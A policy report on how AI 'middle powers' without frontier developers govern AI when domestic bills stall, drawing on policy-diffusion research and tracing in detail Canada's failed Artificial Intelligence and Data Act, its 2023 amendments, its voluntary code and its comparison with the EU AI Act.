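# How Middle Powers Make AI Safety Policy When Domestic Legislation Stalls

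## Middle powers, stalled AI bills and how rules spread between countries

A few companies, nearly all of them in the United States and China, build the most capable AI models, and people almost everywhere use them. Governments in other countries therefore face risks from products whose design they do not control. Several of those governments drafted AI laws in the early 2020s but have not passed them. Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, introduced in June 2022, died in January 2025. Australia's government gave up a plan for mandatory guardrails, and Brazil's AI bill has not become law. Between them, these countries now govern AI with privacy statutes, online safety rules, voluntary codes, one or two safety institutes, and a good deal of material borrowed from abroad, especially from the European Union. It is unclear how much of the borrowed material obliges anyone to prevent serious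 harm.

### Governing without a frontier developer

Scholars of international relations have never agreed on what a middle power is. Some define it by wealth and military strength, others by regional influence, conduct in multilateral bodies, or how a state's own diplomats describe it. A narrower test works better for AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI middle power as a country that hosts no frontier developer (a company that trains models at or near the highest current level of capability) but has a large enough market, or enough standing as a rule-maker, to affect how companies deploy those models. The rest of this report uses "middle power" in that sense.

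The test is based on a country's position rather than its wealth, so Kenya and Nigeria qualify alongside members of the G7. Canada and France are borderline cases because each has a firm that trains and releases its own models, Cohere in Canada and Mistral AI in France. Schwab and colleagues still classed both countries as middle powers in July 2026, because outside estimates put the two firms' training runs below 10^26 arithmetic operations, the threshold for a frontier model in California's law. A country could therefore leave the group after one larger training run.

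Hosting no frontier developer matters to a middle power because developers set a model's abilities during training, before the model reaches that country. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual imagery of children. The choice of training data and the later safety tuning determine whether a model will produce it, and the images can then appear wherever the model is sold.

In a British-style parliament, a bill dies if the session ends before both houses pass it, as AIDA did. A government can also withdraw a bill, or a chamber can leave it waiting for years. In each case, no new AI-specific duty comes into force, and general statutes still apply. A chatbot company that mishandles personal information breaks privacy law whether or not the country has an AI act. But a general statute covers only the harms its drafters had in mind. A privacy commissioner, for example, can object to how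 a company collected personal data but has no obvious ground for asking whether its model gives useful instructions for making a pathogen.

Governments in this position lean on soft law, meaning codes, guidelines, standards and declarations that no one can be legally punished for ignoring. Hard law, such as statutes and regulations, is legally binding. A record-keeping regulation backed by a fine is hard law, while a declaration on catastrophic risk is soft law, however strongly worded. Soft law can gain force later if a ministry makes a code a condition of its contracts, or if a judge looks to an industry standard when deciding what care was reasonable. Schwab and colleagues cite practitioners who expect voluntary commitments to harden in this way into "market expectations that function like regulation". Soft law appeals to ministers who lack the votes to pass a bill, because a code needs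 no vote, but companies can stop following it without legal penalty.

### The EU AI Act in outline

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), published in July 2024, is binding law and the source of much of what middle powers borrow. It sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, puts heavy duties on high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, requires disclosure for chatbots and deepfakes, and leaves most other uses alone. The European Commission's 2021 proposal contained only these risk tiers, and the member states and the Parliament later added a chapter on general-purpose AI models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). These models are trained on large amounts of data, can do many different tasks, and can be built into many products by other firms. Their providers must, with some exceptions for open models, keep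 technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has taken more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Providers of these models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against attack. In June 2026 EU legislators amended the Act to delay the high-risk duties to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI inside products that EU law already regulates. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considered the changes "more cosmetic than real" and a way for Brussels to buy time.

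Because of the delay, a country that models a bill on the Act's high-risk chapter is copying duties that no company in Europe has yet had to meet, so nobody can say how well they work.

### Four ways a policy travels

Political scientists use the term "policy diffusion" when one government's policy choice changes the choices of others. Very different causes produce the same pattern, in which one government adopts a rule and a neighboring government then adopts a similar one. *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008) distinguishes four of these causes.

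Learning means that officials adopt a policy because it worked elsewhere. Competition means that they consider the economic effects of their neighbors' policies and, for instance, hold back a rule that might drive business across the border. Imitation means copying a leader in order to look like the leader. Coercion means yielding to outside pressure. Shipan and Volden illustrate the difference between learning and imitation with the example of a child who avoids a stove after seeing someone burn a hand on it, and another who jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did, without thinking about the consequences.

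Their test case was smoking. They followed the 675 largest US cities from 1975 to 2000 and recorded the year in which each one restricted smoking in government buildings, restricted it in restaurants, or limited young people's access to tobacco. Each city counted as "at risk" of adopting a rule until the year it did so, and then left the data for that rule. The model estimates *p*, the chance that a city which has not yet adopted a rule does so in a given year:

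log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = year effect + *b*₁ · learning + *b*₂ · competition + *b*₃ · imitation + *b*₄ · state law + *b*₅ · state pre-emption + controls

The controls included population, income, education, smoking rates and tobacco lobbying. For each mechanism, the table gives the proxy and its effect on the odds of adoption, first with that mechanism alone in the model and then with all of them together. The last column shows Shipan and Volden's coefficients converted into the same units.

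| Mechanism | Stand-in | Odds of adoption, tested alone | Odds of adoption, tested together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Share of the state's population living under other cities' rules, per ten points | 49% higher | 38% higher |
| Competition | Population of cities within ten miles that lack the rule, relative to the city's own, per standard deviation | 33% lower | 26% lower |
| Imitation | The nearest bigger city in the state has the rule | Three times as high | 58% higher |
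| Coercion | The state has a similar law | 26% lower | 29% lower |
| Coercion | The state forbids cities to legislate | 94% lower | 94% lower |

The estimated effect of imitation shrinks most when the model includes the other mechanisms, because much of what had looked like copying the big neighbor was learning from many cities at once. Imitation also fades over time. When Shipan and Volden used measures of the mechanisms from two years earlier, the imitation coefficient fell by nearly half, while those for learning and competition fell by less than a quarter. Larger cities learned more, imitated less and worried less about competing with their neighbors.

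Two features of the study limit how far it applies to countries and AI. First, Shipan and Volden had no record of any council weighing evidence, so they measured the opportunity to learn. They defended this for smoking rules because researchers had shown the rules to work and cities rarely repealed them, and they warned that the shortcut would be much weaker without such evidence. AI rules have no such record yet. Second, the coercion they studied came from US states, which can override their cities, and it stopped local rules. No government has that authority over Canada or Brazil. Countries put pressure on each other through trade and sanctions, which can lead a country either to adopt a rule or to reject it. Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, notes that a US presidential action of February 2025 signaled an interest in pushing back against EU rules that Washington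 considers unfair.

### The Brussels effect

The best-known account of how digital rules spread between countries is the Brussels effect, legal scholar Anu Bradford's theory of why EU rules spread abroad. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) applies the theory's two forms to AI. In the de facto form, companies change the products they sell outside the EU to fit EU rules, though no law there requires it. In the de jure form, other countries write EU-like rules into their own law.

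Almada lists the five conditions Bradford's theory depends on. The EU market must be worth entering. The EU must be able to write and enforce its rules, and those rules must be strict enough that meeting them satisfies most other countries too. Demand must not collapse when the rules take effect. The product must also be hard to split into an EU version and a version for everyone else. For AI, the dispute is mostly about this last condition, since a company may be able to keep one model and vary only the paperwork.

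Siegmann and Anderljung, writing before the AI Act was final, gave several reasons why a state might copy it. Its officials might expect the EU's rules to be good, or the EU might promote its text in international bodies or attach it to trade terms. Multinational firms that already comply with the EU's rules would also have less reason to oppose a matching law, since it would cost them little extra. These reasons involve different mechanisms of diffusion, so a de jure Brussels effect can result from learning in one country and coercion in another.

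The two forms have different value for safety. If a developer tests a model to satisfy EU rules and sells the same model in Canada, Canadians benefit without any Canadian law. But their government gets no right to see the test results and no way to act if the developer stops testing. A copied law could provide both, but only if it includes the provisions that give officials those powers.

### Law that arrives without its surroundings

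There is old evidence that copied law often disappoints. *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect* (Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard, 2001) sorted 49 countries by how they had acquired their formal legal systems, mostly in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Ten, including England, France, Germany and the United States, had developed their own, and the other 39 had received theirs from abroad. The paper counted a receiving country as receptive if its lawmakers had adapted the foreign law to local conditions or if its people already knew the law's basic principles, as English settlers in North America and Australia did. It then compared the countries on an index of how well their legal institutions worked, which combined ratings for the courts, the rule of law, corruption, expropriation and broken contracts.

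Unreceptive countries scored about 70 percent of a standard deviation lower, after adjusting for legal family and membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Receptive countries scored no differently from those that had made their own law. Unreceptive countries also suffered economically, but only indirectly, through their weaker institutions.

Two cases show what adaptation involves. Colombia copied the Spanish commercial code of 1829 almost blindly, and its lawmakers dropped the rule that the state must approve new corporations, apparently without considering the consequences. At the end of the century they amended the code on a Chilean model and made approval compulsory, just as most other countries had abandoned it. Japan's reformers reorganized the courts in the 1870s and let judges introduce Western rules piecemeal. Early drafts of the codes followed French law, but the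 civil code they finally adopted followed German law and left room for local custom. Berkowitz and colleagues attribute the difference between the two countries to whether people use the law. They argue that people go to court over rules that make sense to them, and that judges and lawyers can develop only law they understand.

The regression covers 49 countries, relies on a fair amount of judgment in the coding, and concerns whole legal systems, so it cannot predict how one AI statute will fare. The mechanism still seems to apply to AI statutes. The AI Act borrows its regulatory methods from EU product-safety law, and Almada doubts that many countries have the technical and legal expertise to apply its provisions on high-risk systems and general-purpose models.

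Development economists have a sharper version of this worry. *Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2012) describes isomorphic mimicry, in which an organization copies the outward form of successful institutions elsewhere and so hides that it does not do their work. After violence in the Solomon Islands, foreign donors paid millions of dollars for a modern courthouse and jail. The courthouse was used twice in its first year, while a backlog of 800 cases kept growing. Mozambique rewrote its budget laws and bought an advanced information system. On an international scorecard, it averaged a B for changes on paper and a C for what officials did in practice, and ministry officials said nobody had asked them what kind of system they needed.

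The authors think organizations keep doing this because pointing to a foreign model that experts have declared best practice is a quicker and safer way to gain standing than producing results. Their evidence comes from poor states that depend on donors, whereas Canada and Australia have capable civil services. But the incentive does not depend on poverty, since a government whose AI bill has just failed also needs to show progress.

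### When two texts look alike

Similar wording in two laws does not establish that the later one copied the earlier. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) applied a similar comparison to the official lists in which governments disclose their own uses of AI. It recorded which of 23 kinds of information each list included, then scored each pair of lists by dividing the number of fields both had by the number at least one had. If templates spread from government to government, lists from about the same time might be expected to look more alike. Pairs that appeared within two years of each other averaged 0.540 and the other pairs 0.504, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.184). The closest match was between two Latin American lists, Chile's and Colombia's, but the next closest was between Mexico's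 and a European one.

Das and Guha conclude that "schema similarity alone cannot establish borrowing". Governments with the same problem may reach the same answer, and the vocabulary for describing an AI system is limited. Two texts may also draw on the same source. The AI Act took its definition of an AI system from the OECD, as Almada points out, so a country whose bill has similar wording may have taken it directly from the OECD. A poor match doesn't rule out borrowing either, because drafters translate and rearrange what they take.

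Better evidence comes from how a text was made. An explanatory memorandum may cite the foreign law. The same consultant or official may have worked on both drafts, or one government may have sent experts to advise the other. Shared errors and oddities are especially strong evidence. A bill that reproduces a clause the EU later deleted was almost certainly based on the earlier draft. Timing also helps if the right dates are compared. The EU's AI Act could have influenced Colorado's AI law, even though Colorado passed its law before the EU formally adopted the Act, because the Commission had published its proposal in 2021. Officials' statements count too, but should be discounted somewhat, since a minister may enjoy the association with Brussels or prefer to deny it.

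### Four questions for every case

Even firm proof of borrowing leaves open whether the borrowed rule protects anyone. Four questions can be put to any measure, foreign or homegrown:

1. Who is bound?
2. What must they do about serious harm?
3. Who checks?
4. What follows if they fail?

A measure that gives a real answer to all four questions contains a safety-relevant requirement. It gives a named party a duty to assess, test, limit or report a serious harm, someone can check compliance, and failure has a consequence. A borrowed name, category, definition or institution without such a duty is surface form. The four questions are this report's own test, and no statute or scholar prescribes them as a set. They are deliberately hard on soft law, which always fails the fourth. A voluntary code may still change what companies do, and evidence that one has should count in its favor.

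A hypothetical clause might read: "Providers of high-impact AI systems shall take appropriate measures to mitigate risks, in line with international best practice." It would bind nobody until someone defined "high-impact", even though it sounds European and uses the word "shall". A foreign developer could also argue that the provider is the local firm that built an app on its model. "Appropriate measures" could mean anything from a bioweapons evaluation to a paragraph on a website. The clause names no inspector or penalty, so it has only the surface form of a binding rule.

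Suppose the drafters rewrite it. Any company that offers the country's users a model trained with more than 10^25 operations must test, before release, whether the model gives substantial help in making a biological weapon, and must send the results to the regulator. The regulator may demand the underlying records, suspend sales and impose a fine. This version has an answer to each question, at least on paper. But if the regulator employs nobody who can read the results, the rule has the same problem as the Solomon Islands courthouse, so the answers to the third and fourth questions have to be checked against the enforcement record as well as the text.

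## Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, 2022 to 2025

The Canadian government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022. The bill would have required companies to reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems, but it did not define "high-impact". In November 2023 the responsible minister proposed amendments that listed the high-impact uses and added duties for general-purpose AI, including an outside check before release, but Parliament did not pass the bill in either form.

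### From introduction to prorogation

François-Philippe Champagne, then minister of innovation, science and industry, introduced Bill C-27, which contained three statutes, on 16 June 2022. One would have replaced the privacy rules in the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act, and another would have set up a tribunal to hear appeals from the Privacy Commissioner's decisions. The third, AIDA, was new. *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27* (Charland, Savoie and van den Berg, 2022) traces the privacy parts to an earlier bill that died when Parliament dissolved in 2021.

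The House of Commons debated the bill on six days between November 2022 and April 2023. During those months Champagne's department published a companion document explaining how AIDA would work. Sookman (2023), a lawyer's commentary, describes the document as an attempt to calm MPs and members of the public who feared that AIDA was "nothing but a shell of a bill". On 24 April 2023 the House approved C-27 in principle, by nearly two to one in each of two votes, and sent it to the industry committee.

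At the committee's first meeting on the bill, in September 2023, Champagne described changes the government was considering. Two days later the committee demanded the drafts, though it agreed to wait for the AIDA text until its hearings turned to AI. The government delivered that text on 28 November, the day of the committee's eleventh meeting on the bill. The Parliament of Canada's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* (2022), the official record of C-27, lists 34 committee meetings, the last on 26 September 2024. The committee never sent the bill back to the House. Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had Parliament prorogued on 6 January 2025, and the bill died when the session ended.

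### What the 2022 text required

AIDA covered only private companies. It did not apply to federal institutions, or to products controlled by the defense minister or the heads of the intelligence agencies. Anyone who designed, developed or offered an AI system, or managed its operation, was "responsible" for it, so several firms could be responsible for one system.

Section 7 would have required a firm selling software for ranking job applicants to assess whether the software was high-impact. If it was, the firm would have had to establish measures to identify, assess and mitigate "the risks of harm or biased output" (section 8) and monitor whether those measures worked (section 9). The firm would also have had to keep records, publish a plain-language description of the software and its safeguards, and notify the minister as soon as feasible if the software caused "material harm" or was likely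 to. The bill defined "harm" as physical or psychological injury, property damage or economic loss to an individual, and "biased output" as unjustified discrimination on a ground listed in the Canadian Human Rights Act.

Almost all of this depended on regulations, the detailed rules that ministers make under a statute without another vote in Parliament. Cabinet would have decided which systems were high-impact, which measures were good enough, what made a harm "material" and when the Act took effect. The Government of Canada's *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)* allowed two years for the first regulations: six months of consultation, twelve of drafting, three of consultation on the drafts and three before they came into force. Even if Parliament had passed the bill immediately, no company would have had duties under it before 2025.

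The bill made the minister the main enforcer. If the minister had reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, they could order a company to pay for an audit, and could then order it to fix any problems the auditor found. If a high-impact system posed a serious risk of imminent harm, the minister could order the company to stop using or offering it. The minister could delegate these powers to an AI and Data Commissioner, but did not have to appoint one, and the Commissioner would have been an official of the minister's own department, which also promotes Canadian industry.

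Under the bill, breaking the rules was an offense. A company that could not show it had taken due care faced a fine of up to C$10 million or 3 percent of its global revenue, whichever was greater, if convicted in the more serious kind of proceeding. AIDA also created three crimes with higher penalties. The most relevant to safety was making a system available while knowing it was likely to cause serious physical or psychological harm, or being reckless about that risk, if the harm then occurred. A company could be fined up to C$25 million or 5 percent of global revenue, and an individual could go to prison for up to five years less a day. The AIDA companion document said that enforcement in the first years would emphasize education and voluntary compliance.

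### What the 2023 amendments changed

In a letter to the committee, the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry (2023) wrote that stakeholders and MPs had asked most consistently for more clarity. The amendments put the definition of "high-impact" in a schedule to the Act. A system would count as high-impact if at least one of its intended uses fell within any of seven classes:

1. decisions about employment, from recruitment to dismissal;
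2. decisions about whether to provide services to a person, which ones, at what cost and in what order;
3. biometric identification without consent, and inferences about behavior or state of mind from biometric data;
4. moderating or ranking content on search engines and social media;
5. health care and emergency services, except medical devices, which another law covers;
6. decisions by courts and administrative bodies about individuals;
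7. assistance to police officers.

Cabinet could still add or remove classes, but it had to consider how severe and widespread the effects would be and whether another law already dealt with them. The list did not include self-driving systems, which the companion document had given as an example of what might count as high-impact.

The amendments also replaced the single "responsible" person with separate duties for firms that supply models, firms that sell systems and firms that run them. These duties applied only once a product was on the market or in use, which excluded research and development. New sections covered general-purpose systems, which the 2022 bill had not mentioned. The Commissioner, previously a delegate of the minister, gained investigative powers directly in the statute, including the power to enter business premises, copy data and test AI systems during an audit. The minister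 kept the power to order a company to stop.

*Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023) merges the amendments into the original text, so readers can see which provisions remained. The amendments would have kept the definition of harm and the fines, and applied the fines to the new duties as well. The table compares the original and amended versions with the EU's final AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024).

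| Duty | AIDA, 2022 | AIDA with 2023 amendments | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manage the risks of sensitive uses | Measures to identify, assess and mitigate risk; regulations decide which systems | Impact assessment, mitigation and tests of the mitigation before release; seven classes of use | Continuous risk management through the system's whole life; listed high-risk uses |
| Assess a general-purpose system | No specific duty | Assessment, mitigation, tests and third-party check before release, whatever the system's size | Evaluation, adversarial testing and mitigation for models with systemic risk |
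| Report harm | Notify the minister of actual or likely material harm | Stop the system and report to the Commissioner after serious harm or a failure of safeguards | Report serious incidents involving models with systemic risk to the EU's AI Office |
| Inform the public | Publish a description of each high-impact system | The same for general-purpose systems; tell people when they are talking to AI; try to make AI-generated content recognizable | Disclose chatbots and deepfakes |
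| Submit to checks | Ministerial orders for records and audits | Commissioner's audits and tests on suspicion of a breach | Commission requests for documents and its own evaluations of models |

Under the 2022 text's incident reporting rule, a company had to notify the minister when material harm was likely. Under the amendments, it had to report only after finding that serious harm had occurred or that its safeguards did not work, but it also had to shut the system down until it had better safeguards.

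### One duty in three texts

Suppose a US developer wants to offer Canadians a new chatbot that can write essays, debug code and answer questions about chemistry. Must the developer assess the chatbot's risks?

Whether the 2022 bill would cover chatbots depended on criteria that cabinet had yet to set. The AIDA companion document said that developers of general-purpose systems would have to document and address risks of bias and harmful content, but nothing in the bill would have held a later government to that. It also said that a model on its own was not a complete AI system, so a researcher who published one openly would have no obligations under AIDA, while a firm that built a high-impact product on it would.

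Under section 7 of the amended text, before releasing the chatbot in Canada, the developer would have had to assess the adverse impacts of any reasonably foreseeable use, establish measures to mitigate the risks of harm or bias, and test whether those measures worked. A qualified third party would then have had to assess, also before release, whether the developer had met these requirements. After release, whoever ran the chatbot would have had to keep assessing and testing it, and a change that created different risks would have made it a new system that needed a fresh assessment.

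This was close to a safety-relevant requirement, since it specified the party, the task, the inspector and the penalty. But eight of the nine paragraphs in section 7(1) referred to regulations that did not yet exist, including those on how to carry out the assessment and who could serve as the third party. The exception, on testing the mitigation measures, was of little use until someone had decided what those measures should be. The duty to mitigate was also narrower than the duty to assess, because it covered only "harm" to individuals and biased output. A developer might have had to list damage to elections as an adverse impact without having any duty to reduce it. A biological attack would have counted as harm, since it injures individuals, though the developer's lawyers could have disputed whether such a use was reasonably foreseeable.

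Article 55 of the EU AI Act binds fewer companies because it applies only to models with systemic risk, so a small chatbot would not be covered. A provider of such a model must evaluate it with standardized, state-of-the-art methods and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, including effects on public health, public security and society as a whole. The Canadian text had a wider reach and required an outside check before release, while the EU text is more precise about testing and covers harms to society that the Canadian mitigation duty left out.

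### Which similarities the government documented

The AIDA companion document said that the act's key definitions and risk-based approach would "reflect and align with" international norms, and named the EU AI Act, the OECD's AI principles and a risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The aim was for Canada's rules to work alongside foreign ones so that Canadian companies could sell abroad more easily.

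In his letter, Champagne identified the sources of particular amendments. The definition of an AI system followed the OECD's new one. The amendments also brought AIDA into line with the EU Act by starting duties when a system reaches the market, setting rules for substantially modified systems, and requiring a written accountability framework, which Champagne compared to the EU's quality management system. By the standard of evidence in the previous section, these are documented cases of borrowing or deliberate alignment.

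By contrast, the minister's letter explains the general-purpose duties by citing stakeholders' concerns, the spread of synthetic media and the principles behind AIDA's own rules for high-impact systems, but no European provision. Canada had joined G7 talks on a code of conduct for advanced AI, and its officials could have followed the EU's negotiations over general-purpose models. But they cannot have copied the final EU text, which appeared more than seven months after the letter. The documented borrowing therefore concerns definitions, scope and management paperwork, and the minister named no foreign model for the duty that came closest to controlling serious harm.

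The origin of section 8 of the 2022 bill is harder to trace. Its wording resembles the first step in Article 9 of the EU AI Act, which is to identify and analyze known and reasonably foreseeable risks, but any risk management manual begins in much the same way. Critics also doubted that the alignment went deep. In March 2023, an MP read out in the House a commentary that described AIDA as "far less prescriptive" than the EU's Act and noted that Canada had chosen the label "high-impact" where the EU used "high-risk" (transcript on openparliament.ca). A later post-mortem on Mondaq, a legal news site, argued that despite the talk of harmony, AIDA had not harmonized Canadian rules with those of Canada's trading partners.

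### Why it was still in committee

Prorogation killed C-27 along with 25 other bills, so this does not show that MPs had rejected it. An account of the bill's failure has to explain why it was still in committee thirty months after its introduction and why no government revived it.

Many critics faulted the government for consulting too little. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault noted that the government had consulted neither the public nor industry before it introduced AIDA. Officials later held more than 300 invitation-only meetings about C-27, but only nine were with civil society groups. Two researchers, Ana Brandusescu and Renée Sieber, wanted Ottawa to drop the law and start again, according to The Logic, a Canadian business news outlet. They thought a new law should protect workers' rights and address AI's power to create monopolies. They also argued that the drafters had missed the chance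 to have separate agencies regulate and promote AI, a lesson governments had learned from nuclear power. Their proposals included independent audits and a larger role for the public in deciding which AI systems to build or retire.

Champagne replied that the government had listened. The amendments responded to complaints about the vague definition, the missing rules for general-purpose AI and the minister's dominance, and the department had promised in the companion document to hold at least two rounds of consultation on the regulations. The RAI Institute's *Canada's Clarification of the Proposed AI and Data Act* welcomed the document and supported the department's leadership. But the consultations would have begun only after Parliament passed the law, and the Commissioner would still have worked inside the industry department.

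If haste explains the thin consultation, the closest mechanism is imitation, in which a government adopts an AI law for the standing it brings. Champagne said Canada could be the first country with a regulatory framework for AI, and the law professor Teresa Scassa replied that there was "no prize" for being earliest. But a government hoping to be first is not quite copying a leader. Learning was hardly possible in 2022 because the EU's own Act was still a draft.

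A related complaint was that AIDA left too much to regulation. Scassa examined this "agile" approach in *Regulating AI in Canada* (2023), and Sookman thought the companion document did not answer the fundamental criticisms. Defenders said the approach let ministers update regulations as the technology changed, and that Canada already used amendable lists in its laws on dangerous goods and hazardous products. They also said that waiting let Canada fit its categories to whatever the EU finally adopted. This last argument seems to be about competitiveness, since the companion document tied compatible rules to market access for Canadian firms. Leaving details to regulation is a reasonable way to write trade rules, but it meant MPs were asked to approve an Act whose main effects they could not see. The 2023 amendments fixed this problem for the list of high-impact uses but did much less to fix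 it for the duties.

Bundling AIDA with privacy reform slowed it because AIDA was clause 39 of a 40-clause bill, so a committee working through the text in order would reach it almost last. Several groups wanted MPs to split it off, partly because the privacy half had wider support. The government saw the two halves as one program, its Digital Charter of 2019, and argued that people would not trust a data economy without both. Bundling is a domestic explanation for the delay and doesn't depend on policy diffusion, but the privacy half did face pressure from abroad. Charland and colleagues explain that companies can move personal data from the EU to Canada without extra safeguards only while the European Commission considers Canadian privacy law adequate, and that a reassessment was due. The threat of losing that status is a mild form of coercion, and Canada faced no comparable pressure to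 pass AIDA.

### Can a middle power have the strictest law?

Technology companies objected that AIDA might be stricter than the EU's Act, according to Ariel Laver, a partner at the law firm Fasken (Mach, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Data Act replacement unlikely under new national AI strategy*). Laver called Canada a "middle power" with a smaller economy than the US or the EU, and argued that "it would be difficult for Canada to have the most restrictive legislation" and still keep AI companies.

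After November 2023, the amended AIDA was in some respects stricter than the EU's AI Act. Its duties for general-purpose AI would have applied regardless of size, whereas the EU reserves its risk-assessment duty for the largest models. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) shows that the EU also excuses free open-source models from some documentation duties. AIDA's duty to shut a system down after serious harm went further still. If someone's use of a chatbot had led "directly or indirectly" to a death, the operator would have had to suspend it in Canada until new safeguards were in place. AIDA was looser in other respects, as it had no list of banned practices like the EU's.

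The government replied that the duties would scale with risk, that the Commissioner would have to consider the size of a business, and that enforcement would begin slowly. Champagne also told the committee that the uncertainty from not acting would make Canada unattractive to investors.

The argument about keeping companies in Canada is weaker against the amended text than against the 2022 text, which also regulated design and development. The amended duties applied to systems offered or run in Canada, wherever the developer was based, so a firm that moved from Toronto to California would still have had to comply to serve Canadian customers. A foreign developer might still withhold its product, and Canada's small market is a real disadvantage in that case. But a law that matched the EU's would give firms little reason to leave, since those selling in Europe would already comply. The objection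 is therefore a much stronger argument against going beyond the EU's rules than against having a law at all. Laver was also speaking more than a year after the bill died, about what others had told him, so his account is modest evidence that these fears delayed it.

### The change of government

The government that won the April 2025 election did not bring AIDA back. Prime Minister Mark Carney had campaigned on economic and national security amid a trade war and US annexation threats (Essex Artificial Intelligence Policy Observatory for the World of Work, 2025). Evan Solomon, Canada's first AI minister, stressed commercialization. In June 2026 the government published a national strategy, "AI for All", which proposed putting AI safeguards into several laws. It has taken this approach with Bills C-34 and C-36. Max Jarvie, a lawyer whom Mach interviewed, saw a gap on responsible AI development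 that he said the government had "deliberately chosen" in order to keep Canada at the forefront.

That explanation again points to competition. US coercion is also plausible because Canada depends on US trade, but Jarvie and Laver both describe a choice about attracting companies, and neither mentions a demand from Washington. The change of government better explains why AIDA was not revived than why it stalled, since the committee had last met on the bill more than three months before Trudeau prorogued Parliament.

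Supporters of the new course say that Canada never needed a single AI statute. In *Canada Cannot Compete on AI Regulation, but It Can Coordinate It*, Stevenson and da Mota point out that AIDA died without producing one enforceable rule, and they want Ottawa to coordinate the rules it already has. The government makes a similar case in Future of Good's *A race to regulate*, listing the Criminal Code, the Competition Act, financial regulations and privacy law as partial protection. It concedes that none of these was written for AI. A developer preparing to release a general-purpose model in Canada has only the voluntary code of 2023 and whatever duties regulators can find in older statutes, with no equivalent of section 7 to satisfy.

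## Canada's voluntary code and safety institute

While AIDA was in committee, the Canadian government adopted two measures that needed no vote in Parliament. In September 2023 it published a code of conduct for companies that build or run generative AI, and in November 2024 it opened the Canadian AI Safety Institute to study the risks of advanced models. Both remained in place after the bill died. In November 2026 Canada also signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration by governments and AI companies.

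### What the code contains

The federal industry department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), wrote the code quickly. It consulted from early August to mid-September 2023, heard from 92 respondents and published the text that September, according to the OECD's database entry on the *Voluntary Code of Conduct* (2026). The code covers generative systems with general-purpose abilities, such as ChatGPT, but not narrow tools such as grammar checkers.

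ISED (2023) divided eighteen measures between developers, which build the systems, and managers, which run them, and added some for systems open to the public. The developer of a public chatbot takes on sixteen measures, while a firm that runs a chatbot only for its own staff takes on five. That firm promises to have a risk management framework, share information with the other firms involved, assess foreseeable harms, watch for harmful use, and label the system as AI if people could mistake it for a human.

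Several of the code's commitments address serious harm. Developers commit to assess "reasonably foreseeable potential adverse impacts", including those from malicious use, and to build proportionate safeguards. They also commit to attack their own systems to find weaknesses (red-teaming), check their cybersecurity and, for systems intended for the public, have a third party audit them before release. After release, they keep a database of reported incidents but don't have to send any of them to the government. The code has no rule for when a developer must stop. If a red team got a model to give instructions for a nerve agent, the developer would owe "proportionate measures", but would decide for itself what those were and whether to release the model.

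Two months later, the minister proposed amendments to AIDA that would have made much the same steps legally binding. The most likely source is the code his department had just published, so the voluntary code seems to have served as a draft for the legislation.

The government also meant the code as a stopgap. Canada's contact for the OECD database submitted an earlier entry on the *Voluntary Code of Conduct* (2025) in July 2025, six months after the bill died. That entry still described measures for firms to apply "in advance of binding regulation" under AIDA. ISED's current text does not mention the bill.

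### Who signed

The code's 46 signatories include Cohere, IBM, Salesforce, the telecoms company TELUS, the bank CIBC, Canada's three national AI research institutes and the body that regulates real estate brokers in Quebec. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Midjourney have not signed, although the OECD entry lists ChatGPT, Midjourney, Bard and Llama as examples of what the code covers.

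OpenAI, Google and Meta did not necessarily refuse to sign. They had made similar promises to the White House that July and may have seen little point in making a second set for a smaller market. Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the Canadian e-commerce company Shopify, publicly refused. He said that Canada needed builders more than referees and should let other countries regulate, which is a clear example of the competition mechanism.

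### The G7 code and the evidence on compliance

In October 2023 the G7 countries published their own voluntary code after talks called the Hiroshima Process. Its eleven points include recommendations that companies test their most advanced models for a range of risks, strengthen cybersecurity and watermark AI-generated content (Sifted, *G7 countries agree voluntary AI code of conduct*, 2023). Canada's code contains all three. But the G7 code offers "voluntary guidance" only to developers of the most advanced systems (Japan's foreign ministry, *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*), whereas Canada's also covers firms that run other companies' models.

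Joint drafting explains the resemblance between Canada's code and the G7 code better than borrowing in either direction. Canada's code came out a month earlier, so it cannot have copied the finished G7 text. Canadian officials were working on both codes at once, and both drew on older material. The European Commission says the G7 code builds on the OECD's AI principles.

The G7 code later gained a reporting system, which Canada's code still lacks. In 2025 the OECD began publishing companies' answers to a questionnaire about how they apply the G7 code, and twenty organizations answered in the first round. The answers are useful for comparing what companies say they do, but the OECD does not audit them.

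Under the Canadian code, a signatory need not report to anyone. An outsider cannot tell whether a company commissioned an audit before a release unless the company discloses it. The best evidence on whether companies keep such promises comes from the United States. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and three colleagues scored sixteen companies on what they disclosed about eight promises from 2023. The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent. The average was only 17 percent for protecting model weights (the files that make up a trained model) from theft, and eleven companies scored zero.

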